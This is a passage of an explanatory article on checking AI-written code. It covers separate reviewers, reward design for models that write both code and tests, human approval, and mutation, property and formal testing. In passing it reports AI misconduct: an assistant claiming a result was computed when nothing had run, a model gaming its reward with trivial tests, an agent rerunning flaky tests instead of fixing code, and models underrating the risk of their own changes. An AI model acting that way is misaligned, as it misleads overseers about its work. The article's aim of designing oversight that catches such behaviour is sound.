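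All of these changes had already passed review, so Codex found faults that the earlier reviewers had missed. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, and in hindsight a vague comment can seem to have predicted it. OpenAI, which sells Codex, also gave no count of false alarms, and without one, a reviewer that objected to everything would do well on this test. A fairer test would mix in harmless changes from the same period and have engineers rate the comments without knowing which changes had caused incidents.

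Past incidents can reveal a conflict only if the checker's own model wrote some of the faulty changes.

### Separating context, model and reward

A fresh session is the easiest remedy, and Khullar and colleagues measured its benefit directly, but it separates only the context. The new session still needs a record of what happened, and the writer's own account is unreliable. Anthropic has a built-in reviewer that rereads Claude's responses alongside the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. Anthropic's *The reviewer* gives examples of what this reviewer looks for, including a result that Claude reported as computed when nothing had run.

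Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that a separate grader with a rubric raised success by up to 10 points in Anthropic's tests on producing structured files. The baseline was an ordinary prompting loop, so the rubric may account for some of the gain.

Measurements also support using a different model as the reviewer, if that model reviews well. A developer can check how well each candidate reviews by running it on the work already collected for the two-by-two test.

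Separating rewards matters when the developer trains the models. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers a single model that learns to write both programs and their tests. If the model can see the program, it can write trivial tests, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. The paper calls this self-collusion, although a single model following its reward is closer to adaptation.

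Their remedy is to train two models from the same starting weights. The program writer earns the share of tests its program passes. The test writer earns more when the program fails, and also for writing valid tests:

test writer's reward = ½ × share of valid tests + ½ × (1 − share of tests passed)

In the simplest case, before a problem has a history of failed tests, if every test is valid and the program passes 80% of them, the program writer earns 0.8 and the test writer earns 0.6. The system runs each test on a known correct solution and replaces any wrong expected answer, so that the test writer can't win by demanding wrong answers.

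The resulting models wrote programs that matched or beat those of models trained on human-written tests. However, the models were small, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The single-model system used for comparison wrote its tests without access to the program, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm trivial tests would have done. The method also requires a correct solution, so it only works on problems that someone has already solved.

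### Who may approve?

A developer can let a model comment on changes without letting it approve them. According to its documentation, Anthropic's code review service always returns a "neutral" result, so it can't block a merge unless the team adds its own rule. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to require approval from a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the code.

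People can't read everything carefully, so some teams reserve their attention for risky changes. Suppose 1% of changes still contain a serious fault after the automated checks, a person would catch half of those faults, and a careful review costs $50. The review pays for itself if a fault would cost more than $10,000:

1% × 50% × $10,000 = $50

If a lenient checker lets the share of faulty changes rise to 2%, the threshold falls to $5,000 and people should read more of the changes. A team that hasn't measured its checker can't set this threshold well.

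The conflict can also return when the model that writes a change estimates its risk. Khullar and colleagues found that models underrate the risk of their own actions, so the model shouldn't decide whether its own change needs human review. Requiring review for a fixed list of sensitive files avoids the problem for those files.

Wang, Osmani and Lunt track how many people approve each Claude Code change and how long each change waits for approval, but these figures don't show how many faults the approvals prevent. The main argument for requiring human approval is still separation of duties.

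### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion

Running a program can produce evidence that no model has to judge. An end-to-end test operates the program as a user would, for example by adding an item to a shopping cart, paying and waiting for the confirmation page. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) prefers such tests for agents because a test of one small part can pass while the whole feature is broken. End-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than tests of small parts, though, and an agent may rerun an unreliable test instead of fixing the code.

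A property test states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For example, encoding a value and then decoding it should return the original. An agent that picks its own examples tends to pick ones that fit its understanding of the task, while the tool can generate cases the agent never considered. But the rule itself may be wrong if the agent also writes it.

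When new code replaces an old system, a differential test runs both on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. The test treats the old system's outputs as the expected answers, even where they are wrong.

A formal proof covers all possible inputs. The developer specifies in a precise language what the program must do, and software such as Lean or Verus checks the proof. But the specification may be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

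Some questions, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient, can't be answered mechanically. For these, *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) has an agent write an evidence file with its reasoning and the material it used. Software checks that the file exists and that the listed material is accurate. If that material later changes, the check fails and the agent must reconsider. Nothing checks the reasoning, but other agents can revisit it later and may find something the first one missed.

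### When the writer also writes the tests

Tests lose much of their value if the model takes the expected answers from its own faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues had five models write programs, kept the faulty ones, and asked the same models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose the hardest fault available for each task.

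A fresh session didn't help if it included the faulty code. Adding the code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average, about as much as keeping the whole conversation. Once the models could see the code, they made little use of the description.

Writing more tests didn't solve the problem either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when told to verify and improve its first set, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than tests written with the code in view, but detected it more. This suggests that tests written with the code in view often reached the fault but accepted the wrong answer.

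In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) examined what a test writer needs to know. Models wrote small Python functions from short requests, and a separate model call wrote tests without seeing the code. One request was for a function that expands a range such as "2-5" into a list of numbers. Claude Opus 4.8's function handled ordinary ranges but gave an obscure error for "1-2-3".

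When the test writer had only the request and a plan for covering different cases, its tests caught 2 of 30 bugs. They caught 27 when it had the full specification as a paragraph, and all 30 when there was one test for each rule in the specification. Tests written from the specification never rejected a correct program, while tests by a model that had only the request and an instruction to try unusual inputs rejected 33% of correct programs. Property tests caught 28 of the 30 bugs, but they also enforced requirements that the model had invented.

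This result is partly explained by the specification containing rules that the original request left out, since nobody can test for a requirement they don't know about. On problems where the algorithm was the hard part, the specification made no difference. Still, the results suggest that one model can write both the code and useful tests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex was used for every role, the specification raised the share of final programs that were correct by 28 percentage points.

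The writer must also be unable to weaken the tests later. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving a test before asking Claude for the fix, and blocking changes to test files while Claude works. If the test was written with the wrong expected answer, these steps preserve the error.

Deliberately adding faults to a program can show whether its tests are too weak. In mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests fail on 70 of 100 versions, their mutation score is 70%. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a system at Meta that shows a model the changes its tests missed and asks it for better tests. This raised the mutation score more than asking for tests that ran more of the code.

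Mutation testing should expose the trivial tests that Wang and colleagues worry about, because those tests would fail on almost none of the altered versions. It won't expose tests that copy the program's mistakes. If a program wrongly divides 5 by 2 to get 2, and its test expects 2, the test will fail when the tool changes the division to multiplication. The test then counts as having detected the change, even though the original program was wrong.

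### What separation costs

Each extra review takes money and time. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its code reviews took about 20 minutes on average. Teams can run them once per pull request or after every update, and running them after every update costs the most, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Someone also has to deal with the findings, which averaged 7.5 on changes of more than 1,000 lines.

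A separate reviewer may also raise more false alarms because it lacks context. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Moving from same-session to fresh-session review lowers the false approval rate from 30% to 18%, as in the two-by-two example, so the reviewer catches 6 more faults. If it also wrongly rejects 4% of the 950 good changes instead of 2%, the team has 19 more false alarms. At 15 minutes each, these take 285 minutes to resolve, or about 48 minutes for each extra fault caught. The switch is worthwhile if a fault that reaches users costs more than that staff time plus the reviews. Giving the reviewer the specification and the reasons for unusual choices could reduce false alarms, but each explanation taken from the writer could also lead the reviewer to adopt the writer's mistake.
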